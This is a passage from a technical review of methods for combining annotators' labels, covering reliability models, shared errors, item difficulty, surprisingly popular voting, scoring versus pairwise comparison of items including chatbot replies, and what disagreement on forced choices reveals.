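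| Data | Answers per item | Measure | Equal weights | Reliability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product matching, yes/no | 3 | F1 | 59.1 | 71.6 |
| Tweet sentiment, yes/no | 20 | accuracy | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Relevance, four options | 4.9 | accuracy | 54.2 | 61.3 |
| Adult content, four options | 8.4 | accuracy | 36 | 36 |
| Emotion, −100 to 100 | 10 | average error | 12.0 | 12.2 |

The large gain on product matching fits the calculation above. Only about 12 percent of the pairs were real matches, and the two kinds of error had different rates. An annotator who spots one difference can safely answer "different", but has to check every feature before answering "same". Methods that modelled separate error rates for the two answers did best.

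Modelling reliability can also lower accuracy. On the relevance labels, a method based on the symmetric-error model was right 48.2 percent of the time, six percentage points less than majority vote, and its accuracy fell once items had more than about four answers each.

On the adult-content task, no method was right on more than 36.5 percent of the websites, which is odd because the average annotator was right 65 percent of the time. Agreement among the annotators was also much higher than on relevance. The people who labelled most of the websites may have been far less accurate than the rest, or the reference labels may be faulty. In either case, a method that learns from agreement was unlikely to do well.

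The table does not support a ranking of formats, because the data sets also differ in subject, annotators and number of answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower with four options because people are worse at such questions, but these other differences may also have contributed. Both four-option tasks also contain ordered levels, but the methods treated them as unordered, and accuracy gives no credit for a near miss. The adult-content ratings run from general audiences to pornography, and three of the relevance options run from "highly relevant" to "non-relevant", with "broken link" as the fourth.

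Only one data set had numeric answers, so the plain mean's win there is weak evidence, but it has a plausible explanation. Suppose ten annotators make independent errors, with a standard deviation of 20 points for five of them and 40 points for the other five. The plain mean then has a standard error of 10 points, and the best weighted mean has a standard error of 8. That gain is modest even when the analyst knows the standard deviations, and having to estimate them makes it smaller.

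The emotion errors do not look independent, however. Individual annotators' root-mean-square errors ranged from 20 to 45 points. Even if every annotator's had been 45, the mean of ten answers would have had a root-mean-square error of about 14 if the errors were independent, but the actual figure was 17.8. The annotators must have shared some errors, or the reference scores must contain errors, and reweighting the annotators would not correct either problem.

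### Newer comparisons

Two years later, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, argued that earlier tests had favoured reliability models by using few answers per item or unusually poor annotators. With at least five answers per item and mostly good annotators, they found that most models did worse than majority vote. Across ten data sets, only their own method beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin.

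Their method avoids extreme weights. It gives each annotator a weight of

(a + number of items labelled) / (b + estimated number of errors)

as if everyone had already labelled a items and made b errors. With a = 10 and b = 2, someone with three correct answers out of three gets a weight of 6.5, and someone with 100 errors in 1,000 gets 9.9. Nobody's weight can fall below 1 as long as b is no larger than a.

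A benchmark from November 2026, *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, covers six data sets with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the classes. The spread is the standard deviation of annotators' accuracies, in percentage points. The last two columns are for models that give each item a difficulty, and the model in the final column also gives each annotator a confusion matrix.

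| Data | Answers per item | Spread | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Difficulty | Difficulty and confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 15 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 10 | 12 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Small photos, few answers | 3 | 6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
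| Small photos, many answers | 51 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The gains seem to depend more on how much annotators differ in reliability than on how many answers each item has. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote on the photos, where annotators were about equally good, even though each photo had only three answers. Six data sets are too few to establish this as a rule. Some of the measured differences between annotators are also due to chance, because many annotators labelled only a few items.

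Confusion matrices helped with the lookalike animals, where people mix up particular species, but not with music, where annotators labelled 67 clips each on average and a confusion matrix for ten genres has 90 free probabilities. When the researchers replaced some annotators' animal labels with random ones, the models' advantage over majority vote grew with the number of annotators affected.

With few answers per item, an annotator's own votes can distort the estimate of their reliability. In the simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a vote weighted by one reliability score per annotator did no better than majority vote when each item had three votes. The score measured how often an annotator agreed with the consensus, but the annotator's own vote was one of the three that formed it, and the consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items.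 Even adversarial annotators had a median weight of 1.9, near the maximum, which fell to 0.4 with seven votes per item.

None of these newer comparisons tests ordered scales, so they leave open whether the plain mean's result in 2017 was typical.

### Predicting a population's answers

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, did study an ordered scale, but with a different goal. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5. They split the people into groups of 20 and 19 and used answers from some of the first group to predict the distribution of the second group's answers.

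They compared regularised averaging with a neural network. Regularised averaging pulls the distribution of the sampled answers towards the typical distribution over all questions, which prevents extreme predictions from small samples. The neural network is trained on questions for which it is given the second group's answers.

| Scale | Reduction in people needed to match averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | almost none (about 17 instead of 18) |
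| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

Averaging gains little from a finer scale because it uses only whether each answer lies above or below a cut. For example, it estimates the share of the population that will answer 2 or lower as the share of sampled people who did. If five people answer −5, −4, 3, 3 and 4, the estimate is two out of five. Answers of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 give the same estimate, although the first set suggests a much more divisive question. A trained aggregator can use that difference. It can also learn that one person is harsher than the others, so that a −1 from this person predicts positive answers from everyone else. A yes/no question has only one cut, so averaging discards no information about the answers.

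The answers used to train the network cost money. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items on a five-point scale, where the goal is to predict which side of the scale people choose. The reduction in the number of people needed is smaller for this goal, at 29 percent.

- Averaging uses 20 answers per item, or 200,000 in total.
- The trained aggregator uses 14 answers per item, or 140,000, plus 20 extra answers on each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000.

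The net saving is 20 percent. At six answers saved per item, it takes about 3,300 items to make up for the 20,000 training answers. The same 14 people would also have to answer all 10,000 items, or the network would have to handle missing answers, which the experiment did not test.

Another weakness of the comparison between scales is that the researchers derived the 2-point and 5-point answers from the 11-point ones, randomly assigning neutral answers to the two sides for the 2-point version. People asked a yes/no question directly might answer differently.

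These results are consistent with the plain mean's success in 2017. Zheng and colleagues wanted one correct score per text, and their weighted methods had to estimate reliability without an answer key. Kagrecha and colleagues predicted the distribution of opinions, using a network that had learned each person's habits from hundreds of questions with known results. They did not test methods that work without such training data. An analyst who has only ten ratings per item is in the same position as Zheng and colleagues, and so has little reason to expect the savings reported in 2025.

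### Shared errors

Reliability models fail most badly when annotators make the same mistakes. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives the example of junior experts who all took advice from the same senior expert. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) explains that if nothing limits how errors may depend on one another, no rule is guaranteed to beat the single most accurate annotator. This is clearest when all annotators give identical answers.

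Suppose two junior annotators always give the same answer to a yes/no question and are right 60 percent of the time. Three other annotators err independently and are each right 80 percent of the time. The classes are balanced and the number of items is unlimited. Majority vote is then right 80 percent of the time. The table shows the results of running the Dawid-Skene algorithm, starting from the vote shares.

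| Round | Estimated accuracy of the juniors | Estimated accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% |
| 3 | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 97% | 58% |
| Eventually | 100% | 56% |
| True values | 60% | 80% |

The model assumes that all agreement comes from the true answer, so the simplest explanation for two juniors who always agree is that they are always right. The algorithm therefore ends up returning their answer on every item with near-certainty, and its accuracy falls to 60 percent. A majority vote among the other three would have been right 89.6 percent of the time.

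More items would not fix the problem, but they can expose it. The final estimates imply that any two of the other three annotators agree on 51 percent of items, but they actually agree on 68 percent. An analyst who compares the model's predictions with the data can see that something is wrong, but can't tell from the comparison alone which annotators to believe.

### Hard items

Differences in difficulty, like misleading items, make annotators err on the same items. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) describes the resulting correlation as small, but it matters more as votes accumulate. Suppose annotators are right 95 percent of the time on half the items and 55 percent on the rest, or 75 percent overall. When three annotators agree, a model that ignores difficulty would put the odds that they are right at 27 to 1. The actual odds are 11 to 1.

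Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested for this in about 4,000 dental X-rays that five dentists had all checked for early tooth decay. They fitted 18 models, generated artificial data from each and compared the data with the dentists' answers. The Dawid-Skene model failed because it could not reproduce how many dentists marked each X-ray as positive. Only three models passed, and all three accounted for item difficulty and had separate error rates for positive and negative X-rays.

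In the most general of these models, the probability of a right answer is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−d(a − b)))

where a is the annotator's ability on items of that class and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination d determines how sharply the item separates able annotators from less able ones, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. With d = 1 and g = 0, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50 percent at difficulty 2 and 12 percent at difficulty 4. The last item misleads even good annotators.

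A model that fits the data better does not necessarily produce better labels. GLAD, a model from 2009, multiplies ability by the item's easiness, so an annotator's weight on a yes/no item is

w = ability × easiness

An item's easiness multiplies every annotator's weight on that item by the same number. If the classes are balanced and the annotators' abilities are held fixed, easiness therefore changes how confident the analyst should be, but not which answer is most probable. It can still affect the labels indirectly, by changing the estimates of ability.

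The 2026 benchmark fits this reasoning. On the sentence pairs, GLAD's F1 score was slightly lower than Dawid-Skene's (92.6 against 92.9 percent). But its probabilities were closer to the true labels, with a mean squared difference of 0.055, compared with 0.066 for Dawid-Skene and 0.083 for majority vote. Analysts who need to know which labels to recheck have more reason to model difficulty than those who only need the labels. In the 2017 comparison, GLAD took over an hour and a half on the relevance data and was slightly less accurate than majority vote, which took half a second.

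Difficulty is also hard to estimate from a few answers. If three annotators split two to one, the item may be hard or one of them may have been careless.

### Test items with known answers

Managers can use items with known answers to test all annotators before the work starts, or hide them among the ordinary items. Zheng and colleagues note that many people refuse an unpaid entry test, and that hidden items cost money without producing new labels.

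The measured benefits of testing annotators were small. On the tweets, annotators took a real entry test of 20 items, and using the results lowered Dawid-Skene's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. With 20 answers per tweet, the method could already estimate reliability well. For the other data sets, Zheng and colleagues simulated a test by resampling each annotator's answers. Dawid-Skene's F1 score on product matching rose by 0.8 points. The largest gain, 7 points for the symmetric-error method on relevance, only brought that method level with majority vote. On the emotion scores, two of the three weighted methods became less accurate. Hidden test items generally helped more as their share rose, but they also made little difference on the tweets.

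The benefits may have been small partly because the entry test only supplied starting values, which the algorithms then revised. In the example with the two juniors, the Dawid-Skene algorithm still comes to favour the juniors and reaches the same wrong solution even if the analyst starts it at the true accuracies of 60 and 80 percent. If the analyst instead keeps the accuracies fixed at those values, the juniors have a combined weight of 0.81 and each of the other three annotators has a weight of 1.39. The juniors then cannot overturn a majority of those three, and accuracy is 89.6 percent.

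That requires enough test items. With only 20, an estimated accuracy has a standard error of 9 to 11 percentage points, so the juniors could easily look as good as the others. The test items must also resemble the real work. If managers choose only clear-cut examples, the test will not reveal a mistake that everyone makes on misleading items.

### Asking what others will say

Another way to correct a mistaken majority is to ask each person for their answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. Prelec and colleagues introduced the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reports their proof that the method's probability of finding the right answer approaches 1 as the crowd grows, even when most people are wrong.

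The Apollo reply falsely states that all three astronauts walked on the Moon. Suppose 90 percent of people would call such a reply correct if it were true, and 60 percent would call it correct even if it were false, because they have not heard of Michael Collins. Suppose also that everyone knows these figures and beforehand considers the reply equally likely to be true or false.

Someone who thinks the reply is correct should put the chance of that at 60 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)) and predict that 78 percent of people will call it correct (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Someone who thinks it is incorrect should put the chance that it is correct at 20 percent and predict 66 percent. The average prediction is 73 percent, but only 60 percent call the reply correct, so "incorrect", which is the right answer, is surprisingly popular.

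The method works here because every prediction is a weighted average of 60 and 90 percent, the shares in the two possible cases. So the average prediction lies between them, while the actual share in a large crowd is one or the other. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out this inequality for questions with two answers and notes that the original method assumes people do not answer strategically.

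People must also have a good idea of how others would answer. Suppose those who call the reply correct predict that 60 percent will agree, while those who know about Collins overestimate how many others know and predict only 50 percent. The average prediction is then 56 percent, and the method gives the wrong answer.

The guarantee applies to large crowds, but typical labelling projects have small ones. With the figures in the first example, the method amounts to accepting a reply only if more than 75 percent of annotators call it correct. Five annotators would accept the false reply 34 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent under majority vote. With 50 annotators, the method would accept it less than 2 percent of the time.

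Predictions also become harder to collect as the number of possible answers grows. A yes/no question needs one predicted percentage from each person, but a full ranking of five items has 120 possible answers, each of which would need its own prediction. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore develops a version that uses partial votes and partial predictions.

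## Should annotators score items or compare them?

Scoring seems to provide everything that comparing does, and more. If an annotator gives one image 70 out of 100 for relevance and another 40, the analyst knows which image the annotator considers more relevant, and roughly by how much. Asking the annotator to compare the two images gives only the first of these. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, connect this argument to the data processing inequality, which implies that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. If comparisons were just sorted scores, they could never support a better estimate than the scores.

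The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons that an analyst computes from scores. People who compare two items may not score each one in their heads and then subtract the scores. For example, someone can see which of two circles is bigger without knowing that one fills 31 percent of its box and the other 35 percent.

### Direct comparisons and sorted scores

Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with seven tasks. For each task, they recruited 100 annotators and randomly assigned each to score items or compare the same items in pairs. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, and counted a tie as half an error. The table gives results from a later version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). Times are medians for the whole task.

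| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, sorted scores | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
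| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Search results and taglines have no known correct order, so for those tasks "error" means the rate at which annotators disagreed with one another. Comparing items worked better than scoring them on six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. Ties may explain part of the difference, because people who round their estimates to the nearest ten will often give two circles the same score.

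Most tasks produced only a few hundred answers in each format, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) pooled six of the tasks, leaving out the circles, and rejected the hypothesis that the 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 comparisons derived from scores follow the same distribution (p = 0.003). This result shows that the two kinds of answer differ, but not which is more accurate.

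The time savings overstate the advantage of comparing, because annotators who compared items gave about half as many answers. Ten photographs make five pairs, so each comparison of ages took about 6 seconds and each estimate about 7. For the ten taglines, each comparison took about 50 seconds and each score about 34. Five comparisons also order only five pairs, while ten scores order all 45 possible pairs.

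### When lower noise makes up for coarser answers

Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons lead to better estimates. Suppose a score equals the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. An annotator who compares items j and k picks j if

w_j − w_k + noise > 0

where w_j and w_k are the true qualities and the noise has standard deviation σ. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If annotators compared items by scoring both and subtracting, the two errors would combine and σ would be √2 σ_c, or 1.41σ_c.

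With n scores spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d scores, so the average squared error per item is σ_c²d/n. For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues prove that the best achievable error in the worst case is between

b₁σ²d/n and b₂σ²d/n

where b₁ and b₂ depend on the noise and on the range of true qualities, but not on n or d. Comparisons are therefore better whenever b₂σ² is less than σ_c², however many items and answers there are, provided there are enough answers for the bounds to apply.

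These bounds are too loose to settle most real choices. In the 2014 version, b₂ is at least 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons win only if σ_c is about nine times σ. When there are many items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold. If annotators reported the difference between two items as a number, the error per item would be σ²d/(2n), because each answer concerns two items. Reporting only the winner keeps 2/π of that information, or 64 percent, which raises the error to

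(π/4)σ²d/n

Comparisons are then better if σ is less than 1.13σ_c. Subtracting two scores gives noise of 1.41σ_c, so direct comparison has to reduce the noise by at least a fifth. If all pairs in a task were equally far apart, the error rates in the table would imply a reduction of 39 percent for circles, 34 percent for piano notes and 15 percent for ages. By this rough measure, comparing is better for circles and piano notes, and scoring is better for ages. Comparisons also become less informative when items are far apart, because everyone picks the same item, so the answers do not show how large the gap is.

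Shah and colleagues also estimated true values on three tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen annotators in each format. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330), while scores gave a very slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a more accurate order of the items on all three tasks.

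The result for distances is doubtful. The 2014 version reported that sorting by score put 46 percent of the city pairs in the wrong order, while the later version reported 20 percent. However, the estimates from five annotators did not change between versions, and ranking by their scores still puts about 46 percent of pairs in the wrong order. One wildly wrong distance can spoil an average, but the unchanged figures may also come from the older data.

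In practice, the best format depends on the task. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both on a few items with known answers before choosing.

### Why scores remain useful on distorted scales

Annotators' scales can differ in more complicated ways than the offset and stretch described earlier. One reviewer's 0.2 might mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can contain useful information beyond each person's ranking even without assumptions about these distortions, contrary to what many researchers conclude.

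The simplest case has two papers and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one paper, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The only assumption is that each reviewer, after reading both papers, would give the better one the higher score. Since each reads only one, there are no rankings to use, and any method based on rankings can do no better than chance at picking the better paper.

Suppose paper A is better than paper B. Reviewer 1 is lenient and would give A 0.9 and B 0.7. Reviewer 2 is strict and would give A 0.3 and B 0.1.

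| Who reads what | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reads A, reviewer 2 reads B | 0.9 | 0.1 | A, by 0.8 |
| Reviewer 1 reads B, reviewer 2 reads A | 0.3 | 0.7 | B, by 0.4 |

Choosing the paper with the higher score is right only in the first row, so it does no better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Their solution is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more strongly when the gap g is larger. One such rule picks the paper with the higher score with probability

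½ × (1 + g/(1 + g))

This is 72 percent for a gap of 0.8 and 64 percent for a gap of 0.4. The rule therefore picks A 72 percent of the time in the first row and 36 percent of the time in the second, or 54 percent overall.

The rule always beats guessing because A's leads in the two rows have a positive sum, counting B's lead as negative. Here the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which equals the gap between the papers on reviewer 1's scale (0.9 − 0.7) plus the gap on reviewer 2's scale (0.3 − 0.1). Both gaps are positive because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. So if the worse paper leads in one row, the better paper must lead by more in the other. The rule gives more weight to larger leads, so it gains more in the row where the better paper leads than it loses in the other.

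The advantage can be very small. If each reviewer would score the two papers only 0.05 apart, and the leads in the two rows were 0.4 and 0.3, the rule would be right 51.4 percent of the time. Protecting against the worst case can also make the rule less accurate in other cases. If both reviewers would give A 0.9 and B 0.7, choosing the higher score would always be right, while the randomised rule would be right only 58 percent of the time. The theorem shows that distorted scores still contain information beyond the rankings, but it is a weak reason to make real decisions at random.

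Wang and Shah extend the method to rankings of more items, where it improves on any estimate that uses only the reviewers' rankings. They assume that a reviewer's scores put the items in the same order as the reviewer's ranking would, so their results do not conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments. They consider this assumption reasonable for careful work such as peer review, but not for quick online tasks.

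### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

The same issue arises when people judge chatbots. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected judgements on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format and checked whether the ratings and comparisons agreed.

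| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favour different responses | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scoring and comparing give different results for about 60 percent of pairs of responses. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2 percent of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

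Much of this disagreement would probably have occurred without a change of format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side chose "equal", agreement was 62.7 percent. Agreement between the ratings and the comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1 percent. But the second figure combined three people's answers in each format, which should have raised agreement further, so the format may still have had some effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their own comparisons after three days favoured the same response only 68 percent of the time.

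Evidence from AI annotators is less affected by differences between people. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with its randomness setting at zero, both rated and compared responses, and the two formats gave different results for 58 percent of about 42,000 pairs. In 8.9 percent of pairs, the model rated one response higher but chose the other when comparing them. The format, or the wording of its instructions, evidently changed this model's judgements.

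Besides asking for a choice instead of a rating, comparison also shows annotators both responses at once. When Bansal and colleagues showed annotators both responses and asked them to rate each one, the resulting order still disagreed with the order from separate ratings on 58 percent of pairs. Seeing another response may therefore change how people judge the first, although random inconsistency could also explain much of this disagreement.

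The format also affected which version of the chatbot seemed best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. Human annotators judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

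| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

People who compared responses clearly favoured the reward model trained on comparisons. Among people who rated them, the two models differed by only 0.7 points on 553 prompts, which could easily be chance. Changing the format therefore reduced the lead to a near tie, but did not convincingly reverse it.

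### Experts who used both formats

Newer studies have the same experts, or experts from the same pool, score items and compare them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

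The specialists agreed more closely when comparing than when rating. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The specialists used the rating scale very differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each level. One specialist's average rating was 2.3 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent across specialists.

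Comparisons had an advantage in this test, because each specialist compared a painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once. Zhao and colleagues also turned the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42.4 percent of the direct comparisons and 28.7 percent of those derived from ratings. The specialists always rated the paintings first, so familiarity with them may have helped when comparing. Rating took 7 hours in total, and comparing took 108. In that time, the researchers could have collected about 15 times as many ratings, and averaging ratings from more experts would also have improved the ranking.

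Zhao and colleagues combine the two formats, using comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to fix the scale:

1. They select paintings on whose ratings the specialists closely agreed, at different levels of the scale. These are the anchors.
2. They calculate a score q for every painting from the comparisons, using the Elo system from chess. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for surprising results.
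3. After each pass through the comparisons, they move each anchor's score part of the way towards a target based on its average rating.
4. They convert all scores to the original scale with the formula

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

where a and b are the values that best fit the anchors. Suppose one anchor has a score of −1 and an average rating of 2, and another has a score of 1 and an average rating of 4. Then a is 1.10 and b is 0, so a painting with a score of 0.5 gets a rating of 3.5.

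A second method, based on a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, produced almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.995. The two methods' ratings differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them, so the choice of method matters little once the anchors are in place. The ratings could still be wrong, because both methods use the same anchors and any error that the specialists share would affect both.

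In a test on legal tasks, comparing answers worked much better than scoring them with a checklist. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write answers to 30 tasks at three levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers to judge them. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, against 54.2 percent for scores, and took less than half as long as scoring. Combining the judgements for each task gave an average correlation with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for scores. The correlation makes the gap look larger because, with only three levels, swapping two neighbouring ones reduces it from 1 to 0.5. The scores also came from detailed lists of points to award or subtract, which may have missed the features that distinguished the three levels, so the result may not apply to a single overall rating.

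### What comparisons cannot supply

Comparisons identify only differences in quality, not whether any item is good enough. Two dangerous replies can produce the same votes as two excellent ones. A developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release therefore needs some judgements of individual replies, or an answer option that refers to an absolute standard.

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, listeners choose the first recording, the second, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". These answers record absolute quality only when the listener doesn't pick a winner. Someone who prefers the first recording may consider both acceptable, only the first acceptable, or neither. If the analyst treats "Both Good" and "Both Bad" as ordinary ties, the information about absolute quality is lost.

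Comparisons also cannot place items on a common scale unless a chain of comparisons links them. Suppose annotators compare ten replies to a medical question with one another, and separately compare ten poems. The results don't depend on the difference in quality between the two groups, so more comparisons within each group cannot help estimate it.

A single link between the groups makes the difference identifiable, but the estimate can be imprecise. If annotators spread 910 comparisons evenly over the 90 pairs within the two groups and one pair linking them, only ten comparisons concern the link. The estimated difference between the groups then has a standard error of at least 0.40σ, even if the two linked items are close in quality. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 190 possible pairs would reduce it to about 0.06σ when all the items are close in quality. Shah and colleagues show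 that comparing every item with one common reference item also works well, with an error that grows with the number of items at the same rate as when annotators compare all pairs.

These designs require comparisons that make sense to the annotators. People may be able to say which of two medical replies is better, but not whether a medical reply is better than a poem. They could still rate how well each one does what the user asked, but the analyst would then have to account for differences in how annotators use the scale.

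## What does disagreement mean when annotators are forced to choose?

Suppose ten annotators compare two chatbot replies, with no option to call them equal, and the vote is five to five. The annotators may all be unsure and picking at random. Half may firmly prefer one reply and half the other. Or all ten may consider the replies equally good and pick one only because they have to.

Unsure annotators may still lean slightly towards the better reply, and collecting more labels can reveal this. If each has a 60 percent chance of picking the better reply, ten annotators will split evenly 20 percent of the time. If annotators are firmly divided into two camps, more labels will only confirm the split, and the developer has to decide how to represent both views. If everyone considers the replies equal, the developer should record a tie.

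In one example from *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the best season of the year. If the two replies are "Fall" and "Summer", people will probably divide by taste. If they are "Fall" and "Autumn", nobody has much reason to prefer either. Both pairs could split the vote evenly, so an even split alone doesn't show whether annotators have different tastes or no preference.

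### What anonymous votes determine

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which explanations of disagreement a forced choice can rule out. They assume that an annotator who was not forced to choose would prefer the first reply, prefer the second, or have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and replies the annotator cannot compare. Each annotator has their own probability of giving each answer.

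For one annotator, let m be the probability of preferring the first reply minus the probability of preferring the second, and let a be the probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities then describe a population's view of the pair:

- the average direction μ, which is the average of m
- persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between annotators
- the share without a strict preference α, which is the average of a

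| Situation behind an even split | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps hold firm views | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone considers the replies equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a strict preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. An annotator prefers the first reply with probability (1 − a + m)/2, and the coin adds a/2, so

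P(annotator picks the first reply) = (1 − a + m)/2 + a/2 = (1 + m)/2

The a cancels out. Averaging over annotators gives (1 + μ)/2, so if each vote comes from a different, unidentified person, the distribution of votes depends only on μ. Unlimited votes would determine μ exactly but could not distinguish two populations with the same μ.

Such populations can be very different. If 70 percent of votes go to the first reply, μ is 0.4, and all three of these populations fit:

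- Everyone picks the first reply 70 percent of the time, at random (τ = 0, α = 0).
- 70 percent of people always prefer the first reply and 30 percent always prefer the second (τ = 0.84, α = 0).
- 40 percent of people always prefer the first reply and 60 percent consider the two equal (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6).

In the last population, the second reply gets 30 percent of the votes although nobody prefers it.

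The size of m can't exceed 1 − a, so α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. There is a single explanation only when the whole population's preference is unanimous, which makes μ either 1 or −1.

### Asking the same people again

Repeating a question reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent. Two different annotators disagree when one picks the first reply and the other picks the second, so

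disagreement between people = 2 × (1 + μ)/2 × (1 − μ)/2 = (1 − μ²)/2

By the same reasoning, an annotator who answers twice, independently, gives different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2. The average of m² is μ² + τ, because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Therefore

disagreement within a person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and subtracting gives

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

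If two people disagree 50 percent of the time and one person contradicts their own earlier answer 10 percent of the time, the difference is 40 percentage points and τ is 0.8. The population could be two equal camps whose members pick their usual side about 95 percent of the time. Alternatively, 80 percent could have fixed views, evenly divided, while the other 20 percent choose at random every time. Collecting four answers per person would help distinguish these cases, because the answers would split two to two for 1.5 percent of people in the first case and 7.5 percent in the second.

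The identity also limits τ, the share of disagreement that is persistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons favoured the same response 68 percent of the time. Two people can disagree on at most half of forced choices on average, so if one person's answers change 32 percent of the time, τ is at most 0.36.

The derivation assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, which fails if people remember what they chose. Suppose everyone picks at random, so τ is 0, but 40 percent of people remember their first answer and repeat it. Disagreement within a person then falls from 50 to 30 percent, and the analyst would estimate τ at 0.4. Waiting longer between the questions reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds, which makes persistent disagreement look smaller.

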